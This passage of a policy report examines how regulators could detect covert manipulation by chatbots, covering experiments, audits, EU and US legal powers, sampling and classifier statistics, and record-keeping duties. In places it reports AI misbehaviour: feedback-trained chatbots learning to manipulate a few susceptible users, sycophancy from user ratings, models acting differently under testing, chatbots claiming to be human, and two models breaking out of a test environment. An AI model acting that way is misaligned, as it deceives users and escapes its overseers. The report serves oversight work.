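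The experiments measured persuasion of every kind, so some people may have changed their minds because the chatbot gave them good reasons. The effects also varied by subject, and were largest for investment decisions and smallest for supplements. Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. An authority in Vienna therefore could not safely rely on a test of American investors to judge how a chatbot sells novels to Austrians.

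Akbulut and colleagues ran simulated conversations for comparison and found manipulative tactics in them more often than in the real ones. They suspect that simulated participants behave differently from people. If so, large automated tests could give a misleading estimate of how often a chatbot manipulates its users, even if they compare models fairly.

### What would an evaluation prove in law?

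A randomised experiment can help an authority show the causal link that the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires. No single customer could show that link. The authority may not need to prove that a particular person was affected. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that EU consumer law asks only whether a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision, and that the AI Act understands distortion similarly. But it warns that the average consumer is a poor guide when a system tailors its messages to each individual.

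Significant harm is harder to demonstrate because researchers can't ethically inflict it on participants, which is why Akbulut and colleagues used invented investments and supplements. An evaluation can show that a chatbot distorts people's decisions, but the authority would still have to argue that the same influence would cause significant harm outside the experiment.

Testing a model also doesn't show how a bookshop has set it up. The model may give balanced advice until the shop adds an instruction to promote certain novels. An evaluator would need the shop's system prompt to test the chatbot its customers use.

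### Inspecting the company

An inspector with access to the company could ask for the system prompt, compare the promoted titles with payments from publishers, and question the person who wrote the instruction. In the bookshop, this might take an afternoon and could settle a question that thousands of conversations held from outside the company would leave open.

Manipulation would be harder to find if the chatbot had learned from users' ratings to flatter them, because there would be no instruction telling it to do so. The inspector could ask what the company had rewarded during training and what its own tests had shown. If an inspector had interviewed the OpenAI testers who had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, she might have learned about the problem before users did. All of this depends on which records the company has kept.

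Inspectors also miss what they don't measure. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of how other industries organise audits, gives an example from face recognition. The US standards agency regularly tested this software for years without comparing its accuracy between demographic groups. After outside researchers exposed the problem, the agency found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. An auditor who checks a chatbot only for illegal content and data leaks could approve one that manipulates people.

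In every established audit system that Raji and colleagues reviewed, auditors had some way to see confidential information. Outsiders who examine AI products have often lacked that access, so a legal right to it matters a great deal.

### Who has the right to look?

The Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in this category, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI has four months to comply, so from the end of December 2026 it must assess and reduce risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being, among other things.

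Article 37 of the act also requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The first platforms on the list had to comply from August 2023 and published their audit reports in late 2024. On a similar timetable, the public would see ChatGPT's first report in early 2028. The auditor will mainly check whether OpenAI has met its duties, including the duty to assess risks properly. The audit could reveal manipulation, but only if OpenAI or the auditor treats it as a risk worth testing.

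The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine to bring it under these rules. But the act's ban on manipulative design applies to online platforms, so OpenAI may have to assess whether ChatGPT harms its users' well-being without being subject to that ban. The AI Act's own ban would still apply.

The AI Office can do more than an auditor hired by the company. It can inspect the systems it supervises, and since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its availability and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

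The AI Office's first formal step was to send requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models pose what the law calls systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Such requests can reach a company that nobody has complained about, but the company writes the answers itself. An authority has to test the chatbot or examine the documents to find out whether the answers are true.

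*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect. The unit must also examine many other risks, including cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. If the regulator learned of a break-in that way, it is unlikely to discover subtle manipulation without looking for it.

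The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks providers of the most advanced models to assess their own models for four systemic risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. It mentions influence that people are unaware of or can't reasonably detect. But the code is voluntary, and it concentrates on the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, so a single bookshop would probably fall outside it.

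That bookshop would also be too small for the Digital Services Act's yearly audits. A national authority would be responsible for inspecting it under the AI Act, and many countries have been slow to prepare. According to Yicai, only eight EU countries had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions for a general study without a complaint or any suspicion that they broke the law. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how they make money from users' engagement, develop characters and test for harm to children. Such orders are well suited to finding hidden practices, but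 they have the same weakness as the AI Office's questions.

### Do inspections change how companies behave?

The best evidence comes from workplace safety. California's safety regulator randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected in high-injury industries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but did not.

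Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces than at the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The regulator picked which workplaces to inspect at random, so earlier differences between them are unlikely to explain the improvement. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or made companies more likely to close.

This is strong evidence that an inspection can do good even when no worker has complained. Chatbot inspections are less certain to work as well. A safety inspector can see an unguarded saw and tell the owner to cover it, but a chatbot inspector may have to decide whether a friendly recommendation is manipulative. A manager may also be glad to prevent injuries because they cost the company money, but less willing to stop covert steering that earns it money.

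Inspections could still help deter a company that cares only about profit. In the earlier example, the maximum fine deterred covert steering only if the chance of receiving it was above 7.1%. Suppose an authority randomly inspected one company in ten each year, found covert steering in 70% of the inspected companies that practised it, and always imposed the maximum fine. The chance of a fine would then be 7%, just short of the threshold, even if nobody complained. With a smaller fine or less thorough inspectors, the authority would have to inspect more companies.

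Few authorities inspect on that scale. Raji and colleagues found that complaints or risk estimates often prompt public inspections, because regulators lack the resources to visit everyone.

### Who pays the auditor?

The Digital Services Act avoids part of this problem by making companies pay for their audits. But an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Raji and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest can arise when companies choose and pay their auditors, and that companies can use a favourable report to hide deeper problems. The Act limits these conflicts by restricting auditors' other work for the same company and requiring the company to change auditors after ten years. An authority could reduce them further by choosing the auditor itself and billing the company.

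Industry-funded auditors don't always judge products leniently. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that makers of some of the products the institute evaluates help fund it, yet the institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating. Campaign groups can be biased toward harsh findings, since alarming results attract attention. ParentsTogether Action published its full transcripts, so readers can judge the replies themselves.

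Thorough testing also takes a lot of time and people. ParentsTogether Action needed about 50 hours to test 50 of Character.AI's 18 million chatbots. Google DeepMind needed more than 10,000 participants to test one model on three topics, and companies regularly replace their models. Automated tests take much less time and fewer people, but they may not reflect how real people respond. A system may also behave differently when it is being tested.

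### The few users a test can miss

Even a well-funded auditor may miss manipulation if the chatbot manipulates only certain users and the testers don't resemble them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. In some experiments, only 2% of these users rewarded manipulation, but the chatbots still learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally towards nearly everyone else.

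If 2% of real users were susceptible in this way, an auditor who chose 20 at random would have only about a one in three chance of including at least one susceptible user. Testing with an invented user might not help, because the auditor may not know which combination of traits the chatbot responds to.

This experiment used simulated users and fairly small models, so it shows that such targeting can develop, not that it is common in products. The following year, users' ratings may also have helped make ChatGPT sycophantic, but the flattery was so widespread that many users noticed. Targeted manipulation would produce fewer complaints and be easier for testers to miss.

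Later tests have covered a wider range of situations. *SAFE-Teen*, for example, includes 983 conversation versions. But Akbulut and colleagues left companionship, romance and highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future research. In these areas, an auditor might learn more from a random sample of real conversations, because it would already include susceptible users.

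## How many conversations must be sampled?

In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so harmful ones appear about as often as they do in ordinary use. The sample size needed depends on how rare the harm is and whether a reader can recognise it in a single conversation.

### Finding at least one case

Suppose a harm has a prevalence of p, meaning that it occurs in a share p of all conversations. One randomly chosen conversation is free of the harm with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that a sample of n conversations contains at least one case is therefore

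1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a rare harm, this chance reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. The rates of severe disempowerment potential in conversations with Claude, as rounded by Anthropic, give these sample sizes:

| Severe potential for | Prevalence | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | About 3,900 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 2,100 | About 6,300 |
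| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | About 18,000 |

Sharma and colleagues put the first rate at 0.076%, or 1 in 1,316, which is close to the rounded figure. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the smaller model that screened out irrelevant conversations also discarded slightly more than 10% of the relevant ones. Rates may also be quite different for other chatbots. Nobody has measured how common covert steering is, so a regulator looking for it would have to choose the lowest rate it wanted to be able to detect.

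A sample with no cases does not rule out the harm. If 600 random conversations contain none, the true rate could still be as high as 3/600, or 1 in 200. If the true rate were 1 in 1,300, a sample of 600 would contain no cases 63% of the time.

Measuring a rate takes far more conversations than finding one example. A sample of 3,900 would contain three cases on average, but a regulator that found exactly three could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 1 in 450 and 1 in 6,300. To estimate the rate to within 20% either way, it would need

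n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.2² × p),

or about 125,000 conversations at a prevalence of 1 in 1,300. The 1.96 comes from the usual 95% level of confidence.

The share of people affected can be much higher than the share of conversations. Someone who has 100 conversations a year would have about a 7% chance of at least one severe case if the cases were spread evenly, but they probably aren't. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. A regulator that wants to know how many people are affected should therefore sample users and look at several conversations from each.

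### Most alarms would be false

Few regulators could read 125,000 conversations, so they would need a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a sample of 130,000 with a prevalence of 1 in 1,300, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
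| Harmless | 1,299 | 128,601 | 129,900 |
| Total | 1,389 | 128,611 | 130,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,389 flags are correct, or about 6.5%. The classifier wrongly flags only a small share of harmless conversations, but there are so many harmless conversations that the false flags outnumber the real cases. If the regulator published the number of flags as its estimate of harm, it would overstate the harm by a factor of about fourteen.

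People therefore have to review what the classifier flags. At five minutes each, 1,389 conversations would take one person about 116 hours, or three working weeks. Many of the severe cases that Sharma and colleagues describe ran to dozens or hundreds of messages. At half an hour each, the review would take one person about 17 weeks, and having a second person read every conversation would double the hours.

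Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, tried this kind of review on Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes it. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in six. A language model classifier flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, so 55% of its flags were right. If such signs had appeared in 1 in 1,300 conversations instead of 1 in 100, only about 8% of its flags would have been right at the same error rates.

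A stricter classifier leaves clinicians fewer conversations to review. The researchers ran theirs four times on each conversation, in two batches that each started with 10,000 conversations. In September 2025 they counted a conversation if at least one run flagged it, and clinicians confirmed 45 of the 276 they reviewed. In December they required three flags out of four, and clinicians confirmed 35 of 68. Clinicians reviewed about a quarter as many conversations under the stricter rule, which may also have missed some cases.

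Reviewing only the flagged conversations can't show what a classifier missed. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) therefore had people check 5,000 conversations that an automated check had passed. Of the 4,800 that a language model had labelled harmless, four were toxic. For a rarer harm, 5,000 might not be enough. In the example above, about 1 in 12,900 unflagged conversations is harmful, so a check of 5,000 would have a one in three chance of finding any.

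Regulators can reduce the computing needed by using two classifiers. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a lightweight program to pick out suspicious replies and a language model to judge only those. On a public collection of chatbot conversations, this cut the language model's workload by 97.1%. In their own test, 86% of the flags were correct and the system caught 76% of the relevant replies, averaged over eight kinds of behaviour. But the researchers had deliberately included many examples of the behaviour in that test, so a larger share of flags would be wrong in ordinary use.

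### Who decides what counts as harmful?

Akpinar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, looked for chatbot behaviours such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human relationships. They did not judge whether users had been harmed, because harm depends on the person and may only become clear over many conversations. They acknowledge that choosing which behaviours to monitor is partly a value judgement.

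If a company makes that choice, it can leave out whatever earns it money, so a regulator should write the definition, with examples of what does and doesn't count, before anyone sees the results. The regulator should also require the classifier to have a "nothing wrong" option. In guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question requires one.

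Two people applying the definition should usually reach the same answer, but a simple percentage can make their agreement look better than it is. If each of them flagged a random 1% of conversations, they would agree on 98%, nearly always because neither had flagged anything. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

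Kappa measures agreement between two people on a scale where flagging at random would score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The clinicians reviewing Ash agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, which gives a kappa of about 0.9 if both confirmed risk at the overall rate. Manipulation is probably harder to judge, since Smith and colleagues agreed only moderately about a chatbot's tactics.

### Steering that no single conversation shows

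A careful reader can recognise some manipulation in one transcript, such as a chatbot claiming to have felt abandoned. But covert steering may be undetectable in a single transcript, because each of the bookshop's recommendations can be reasonable on its own.

An official would have to count how often customers choose promoted books and compare that with customers whose chatbot has no instruction to promote them. The size of each group depends on how large a difference she wants to detect. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If a share a of one group and a share b of the other choose promoted books, each group needs

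n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. For the search page and the persuasive chatbot tested by Salvi and colleagues, a is 0.224 and b is 0.612. Then 7.85 × (0.174 + 0.237) / 0.388² = 21.4, so 22 people per group are enough.

For opinions on a scale, researchers often measure the effect as d, the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. Each group then needs

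n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 22.4% against 61.2%, search page and persuasive chatbot | 22 |
| 26.8% against 40.7%, neutral chatbot and hidden persuasion | About 180 |
| 22.4% against 25.4%, a shift of 3 points | About 3,200 |
| 0.034 standard deviations, the hidden political persuasion | About 13,600 |

Strong steering is therefore easier to detect than a rare harm, provided there is a comparison group. Forty-four customers could be enough to detect steering, but finding one case of a harm that occurs in 1 in 1,300 conversations takes a sample of thousands. The samples differ in size because every customer who chooses a book adds some evidence of steering, while most conversations in a search for a rare harm add almost none.

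Halving the effect of steering quadruples the sample needed to detect it. An effect of 0.34 standard deviations requires about 136 people per group. If the subject comes up with only one user in ten, the average effect across all users falls to 0.034 and the requirement rises to 13,600 per group. The regulator would need far fewer users if it sampled 1,360 per group and compared only the 136 or so who raised the subject. It would have to select them by what they asked before the chatbot could influence them, since a chatbot with a hidden goal may raise the subject itself.

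Knowing people's earlier views also reduces the sample needed. Velez and colleagues studied 2,566 people, and the uncertainty in their measured effect was less than half what the simple formula implies, probably because they had asked participants about basic income beforehand. With the same reduction in uncertainty, about 2,800 people per group might be enough instead of 13,600. A regulator with only transcripts would rarely know people's earlier views.

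An official needs more data to search for steering when she has no particular suspicion. If she tested 1,000 novels separately at the 5% level, chance alone would make about 50 appear to be promoted. To avoid these false positives, she could use a much stricter level for each novel, but she would then need roughly three times as many conversations.

### Where would the comparison group come from?

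The promoted books in the bookshop experiment were chosen at random, but a real shop doesn't choose them that way. Publishers may pay to promote novels that are already likely to sell, and customers might choose those more often whichever chatbot they used.

The authority could compare sales before and after the shop added the instruction, but a film or a prize might have boosted the same books. A better test would be to require the shop to remove the instruction for a random half of its customers for a few weeks. The shop could object that it would lose sales, but a loss of sales would suggest that the instruction works.

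The authority could also test the chatbot without experimenting on customers. It could take the opening requests from several thousand real conversations and send each one to two copies of the chatbot, one with the shop's instruction and one without it. If the copy with the instruction recommended promoted novels far more often, the instruction would be the likely cause. This test would show how the chatbot behaves but not what people buy, and it would miss anything that happens later in a conversation.

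The authority could also check how the chatbot treats lonely customers by sending it pairs of requests that are identical except that one mentions loneliness, then comparing the replies. Paired testers use the same method to compare how a landlord treats otherwise similar applicants.

### How companies already analyse conversations

AI companies can examine far more conversations than any complaints office. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that Anthropic uses to do this. A language model summarises each conversation without private details. The tool then groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and gives each remaining group a title and description. Another check removes descriptions that contain private information. Staff see the descriptions and counts without reading the conversations.

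Analysing 100,000 conversations this way cost an estimated $48.81. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio identified the right broad topic 94% of the time. It also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. The pattern was not visible in individual conversations, so the case is a useful precedent for detecting covert steering. But these accounts were misusing the chatbot, so Anthropic had good reason to look for them.

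Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Broad classifiers first checked for signs such as loneliness or dependence, and narrower ones then checked for details such as the chatbot calling a user by a pet name. No person read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months, which can reveal a growing attachment that no single conversation would show.

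One version of OpenAI's classifiers checked each message and flagged the whole conversation if any message matched. Phang and colleagues note that this can cause more false alarms in long conversations. With a false-positive rate of 1% per message, a harmless conversation of 100 messages would have a 63% chance of being flagged, by the same formula that gives the chance of finding at least one case.

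In 2026 Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organization METR put their own questions to its tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Each team received results from about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations. Anthropic agreed not to block unwelcome findings, but it drew the samples and removed or edited up to 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, for example to hide how people had got around its safeguards.

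Anthropic (2026) reports that small changes in a question's wording could produce misleading categories, and that mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. It also warns in its guidance that the tool's descriptions tend to exaggerate problems and "cannot be used to make strong claims about the prevalence" of harms. It recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how common something is. A regulator would also need permission for a few officials to read some of the conversations to check the classifier.

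Setting a minimum group size to protect privacy can hide rare harms. At a prevalence of 1 in 6,000, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 42 cases. If the tool discarded every group with fewer than 50 conversations, those cases would not appear in the results. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum sizes substantially to better protect users, which would make this problem worse.

Other companies use similar limits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reports only figures that combine data from more than 200 users. *Urania* (2025) describes a tool with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the published results. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) uses that tool to study requests to Google's image generator. Clio does not guarantee differential privacy. Annamalai, De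 Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed that an outsider could extract private details from a local copy of Clio, though Anthropic considers this type of attack impractical on its real system.

### Can a company choose its own sample?

An American copyright case shows that a court can make a company hand over a full sample of conversations when the company would rather choose which ones to provide. News organisations suing OpenAI asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal information removed. It later wanted to provide only the ones involving the plaintiffs' works. On 5 January 2026 a judge upheld an order for all 20 million, National Law Review (2026) reports. In March the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of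 ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

A regulator looking for manipulation would need far fewer than 20 million conversations, which would contain about 15,000 cases at a prevalence of 1 in 1,300. Sampling only as many as it needs would expose fewer people's private lives to officials.

To keep the company from choosing favourable conversations, the authority could draw the sample in four steps:

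1. The company provides a list of identification numbers for every conversation in a given period, without their contents.
2. The authority compares the length of the list with other records, such as the company's bills for computing.
3. The authority picks numbers at random.
4. The company removes names and contact details and hands over exactly those conversations.

Officials could test whether the list is complete by holding some conversations themselves beforehand, then looking for them on it. If the company had left out a random 10% of conversations, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 test conversations would be missing. But a company that removed only suspicious conversations might leave all 30 in place, unless some officials had posed as the kind of user the company steers.

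The authority would also have to check which customers the list covers. The 20 million ChatGPT conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out those of business customers and of companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Anthropic's studies with Clio have similar exclusions. A bookshop's chatbot built on either company's model would therefore have been missing from that company's data, even if it steered every customer.

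Some conversations can't be sampled, because the chatbot runs entirely on a person's own phone or computer or because the service encrypts conversations so that the company can't read them. If a fifth of conversations were hidden and harm were ten times as common among them, a sample of the rest would give an estimated rate of 1 in 1,300 when the true rate was about 1 in 460. Users could volunteer their conversations, but people who feel manipulated might be more willing to volunteer, and those with the most private conversations less willing. For these chatbots, the authority would have to rely mainly on testing the software.

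Even a complete and honest sample can mislead an authority that doesn't know which instructions the chatbot had during each conversation. Suppose the bookshop told its chatbot to promote certain novels only on alternate weeks. An official who pooled all the conversations would see only half the effect, and would need about four times as many conversations to detect it. If she knew the dates, she could use the weeks without the instruction as her comparison group.

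## What records must companies keep?

An official can tell which weeks the chatbot had the promotional instruction only if the bookshop kept a dated copy of every system prompt. If a customer complains a year after buying her novel, the shop may have rewritten the prompt many times and switched to a newer model, so testing the chatbot would show only how it behaves now. The official could question the staff, but people forget and some will have left.

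Logging means recording what a company told its system to do, what the system did, and when anyone changed it. Most of the controversy is about logging conversations, which are the most private records a chatbot company holds, though other records are often more useful.

### Four kinds of record

| Record | What it could show about the bookshop | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The chatbot told a customer that a novel had nearly sold out when it hadn't | Whether anyone had instructed it to say so |
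| System prompts and model versions | The shop told the chatbot to promote ten titles on alternate weeks | Why the shop chose those titles |
| Objectives, sponsorship deals and reward settings | Publishers paid for the promotion, or training rewarded the chatbot for sales | What the chatbot said to a particular customer |
| Results of internal experiments | The shop knew that lonely customers bought more when the chatbot flattered them | How many customers it flattered afterwards |

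Only a transcript shows what a chatbot said to one person. Phillips recounts in *The Ticker Tape* that several companion chatbots told her in November 2026 that they were human, and she kept screenshots. Anyone who reads them can see that the claim is false. It is harder to tell from a transcript whether a warm description of a promoted novel is deceptive, because it might simply be good advice.

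A dated system prompt could settle the bookshop case in minutes if the record is complete. But the shop could leave the prompt neutral and mark the promoted novels in its product database, with a rule that puts marked books first. It could also include the instruction to promote them only for certain customers. A useful log therefore has to include everything the shop's software adds to a conversation and record the version number used in each one.

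If a chatbot learned to flatter people during training, as GPT-4o may have done from user ratings, the evidence would be in the reward settings, which define what counts as success in training. Sponsorship contracts would explain why a shop favoured certain novels over others.

The results of internal experiments could be the most damaging records for a company. Online shops often test a change on a random group of customers first, which gives them a comparison group that an authority would struggle to create. The results also show what managers knew, so managers have a reason to stop testing or to avoid writing the results down. A law could require companies to write a short summary of the results of every experiment on customers.

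### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications and help monitor how the system works. The article specifies minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Companies could therefore dispute whether a new system prompt is an event they must log.

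Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and RGPD's *Automatically generated logs* reproduces its main rule. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the matching duty for deployers. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

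These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 delayed the three articles without changing their content. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in certain sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety law. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the sensitive areas, and medical devices among the products. A system already on the market when the duties start will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly.

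The bigger gap is that most chatbots are not high-risk under the Act. A general assistant, a virtual companion or a bookshop's chatbot doesn't become high-risk by talking to millions of people. But the Act's high-risk list does include systems intended to influence how people vote, so a campaign that built a chatbot to win votes would have to keep logs. The list also includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which could cover a chatbot that detected sadness in a customer's voice but not one that detected it in her typed messages.

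Even for high-risk systems, the six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with how long enforcement takes. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot did have to keep logs, and the reader in Vienna complained under the GDPR five months after her purchase. Under the new procedure, the Austrian authority would have six weeks to pass an admissible complaint to Ireland, and the shop could lawfully delete the log before that deadline. The AI Office can impose penalties for up to five years after an infringement ends, ten times the minimum period for logs.

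The AI Office can order a company to keep relevant data, which would preserve its current system prompt but can't recover one the company deleted last year.

Some other duties do apply to ordinary chatbots. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes what the model is designed to optimise for, and the EU's voluntary code of practice asks them to keep earlier versions of it for ten years. This is close to a record of the model's objectives, but it doesn't cover the prompt the bookshop later writes or any contract it signs with a publisher. An independent bookshop is also far too small to fall under the Digital Services Act's rule on advertising records, which applies to very large platforms and search engines. They must publish an archive of their advertisements, including who paid, and keep each entry for a year after the advertisement last appeared.

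### What companies must report

The AI Act also requires some companies to report problems without being asked. According to PPC Land, providers of large models must report serious incidents, among other matters. The duty applies to models with systemic risk, and the provider must report to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident for AI systems as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

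A chatbot that encouraged a suicide could meet that definition. Ten million slightly biased book recommendations probably would not, unless the authority could show that they breached fundamental rights law. The provider also has to recognise the harm, and it could miss harm to a satisfied customer, just as hospital staff missed many injuries.

Under SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and how they stop the chatbot from encouraging such thoughts. The reports may not contain personal information about users, and the office will publish the data.

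These reports could reveal an operator that has no working safeguards. The number of referrals is harder to interpret, because a high figure could mean that many users are in distress or that the software is good at detecting it. The reports will not cover cases in which a chatbot makes a lonely person dependent on it but suicide never comes up. The law also exempts chatbots that companies use only for customer service, so a Californian bookshop would probably not have to report anything about its chatbot.

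### Recorded calls at investment firms

The closest precedent for compulsory records of sales conversations is in finance. Since January 2018, the EU's MiFID II rules have required investment firms to record phone calls and keep electronic messages about client orders, including conversations that were meant to lead to a transaction but didn't. Firms must tell clients they are being recorded, and clients can ask for a copy. Firms must keep the recordings for five years, or seven if the regulator asks, in a form that nobody can alter. If a client gives an order in person, the firm can keep written notes instead, though the seller usually writes them.

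An investment firm must also keep an internal list of the commissions it receives from third parties. The equivalent for the bookshop would be a list of payments from publishers, which an inspector could compare with the system prompt without reading any conversations.

There is mostly indirect evidence that these rules have helped to prove mis-selling, the sale of unsuitable products through bad advice. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, listens to recordings of sales calls when they exist. A recording can decide a case that would otherwise depend on whose memory the ombudsman believes. But there are no good figures on how many customers have won because of the recording rule, or on whether firms now mis-sell less.

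Stored messages have proved more clearly useful in cases of market rigging. When Britain's financial regulator fined Barclays in 2012 over the interest rate benchmark LIBOR, it quoted messages in which traders asked colleagues to submit rates that suited them. The evidence was very strong, but some of the requests dated from 2005, and years passed before a regulator looked at them.

Unlike the bookshop's customer, an investor who loses money has a reason to complain, and her complaint leads someone to check the recording. MiFID II reduces this reliance on complaints by requiring firms to check their recordings periodically, whether or not a client has complained. Recording calls about orders also intrudes less on privacy than recording chatbot conversations, because the calls are mostly about the order, whereas people talk to chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and debts.

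### The case against keeping chats

Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, companies may process only the personal data they need for a particular purpose. Under a separate principle, they may keep it no longer than necessary. Storing everyone's chats for five years because a few might prove useful is hard to reconcile with either principle. The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the amended AI Act took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

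In 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the EU's highest court struck down a milder scheme, a directive that required telecoms companies to store data about phone calls and online communications for six months to two years. The directive covered who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said, which chat logs would include. The judges objected, among other things, that it applied to practically everybody, including people with no connection to any crime.

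Stored chats can also be used for purposes their writers never had in mind. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The newspaper had asked OpenAI to store content even if users had deleted it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). Users who had deleted conversations lost control of them because of a lawsuit that did not involve them.

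OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required the company to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

OpenAI then fought the publishers' demand for 20 million conversations. In a letter to the judge, quoted by Willison (2025), it argued that courts don't let plaintiffs suing Google dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. It also said that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. This is a strong objection, but the remaining 0.01% would still be 2,000 conversations. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the lecturer Ryan Kriger replies that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't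 collect so much data.

Publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement accuse it of deleting and withholding evidence. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) asks the court to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of output logs. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, the publishers also allege that OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use, and that it blacked out so much of the 20 million sample that it was unusable. If they are right, OpenAI's concern for privacy also helped it withhold evidence.

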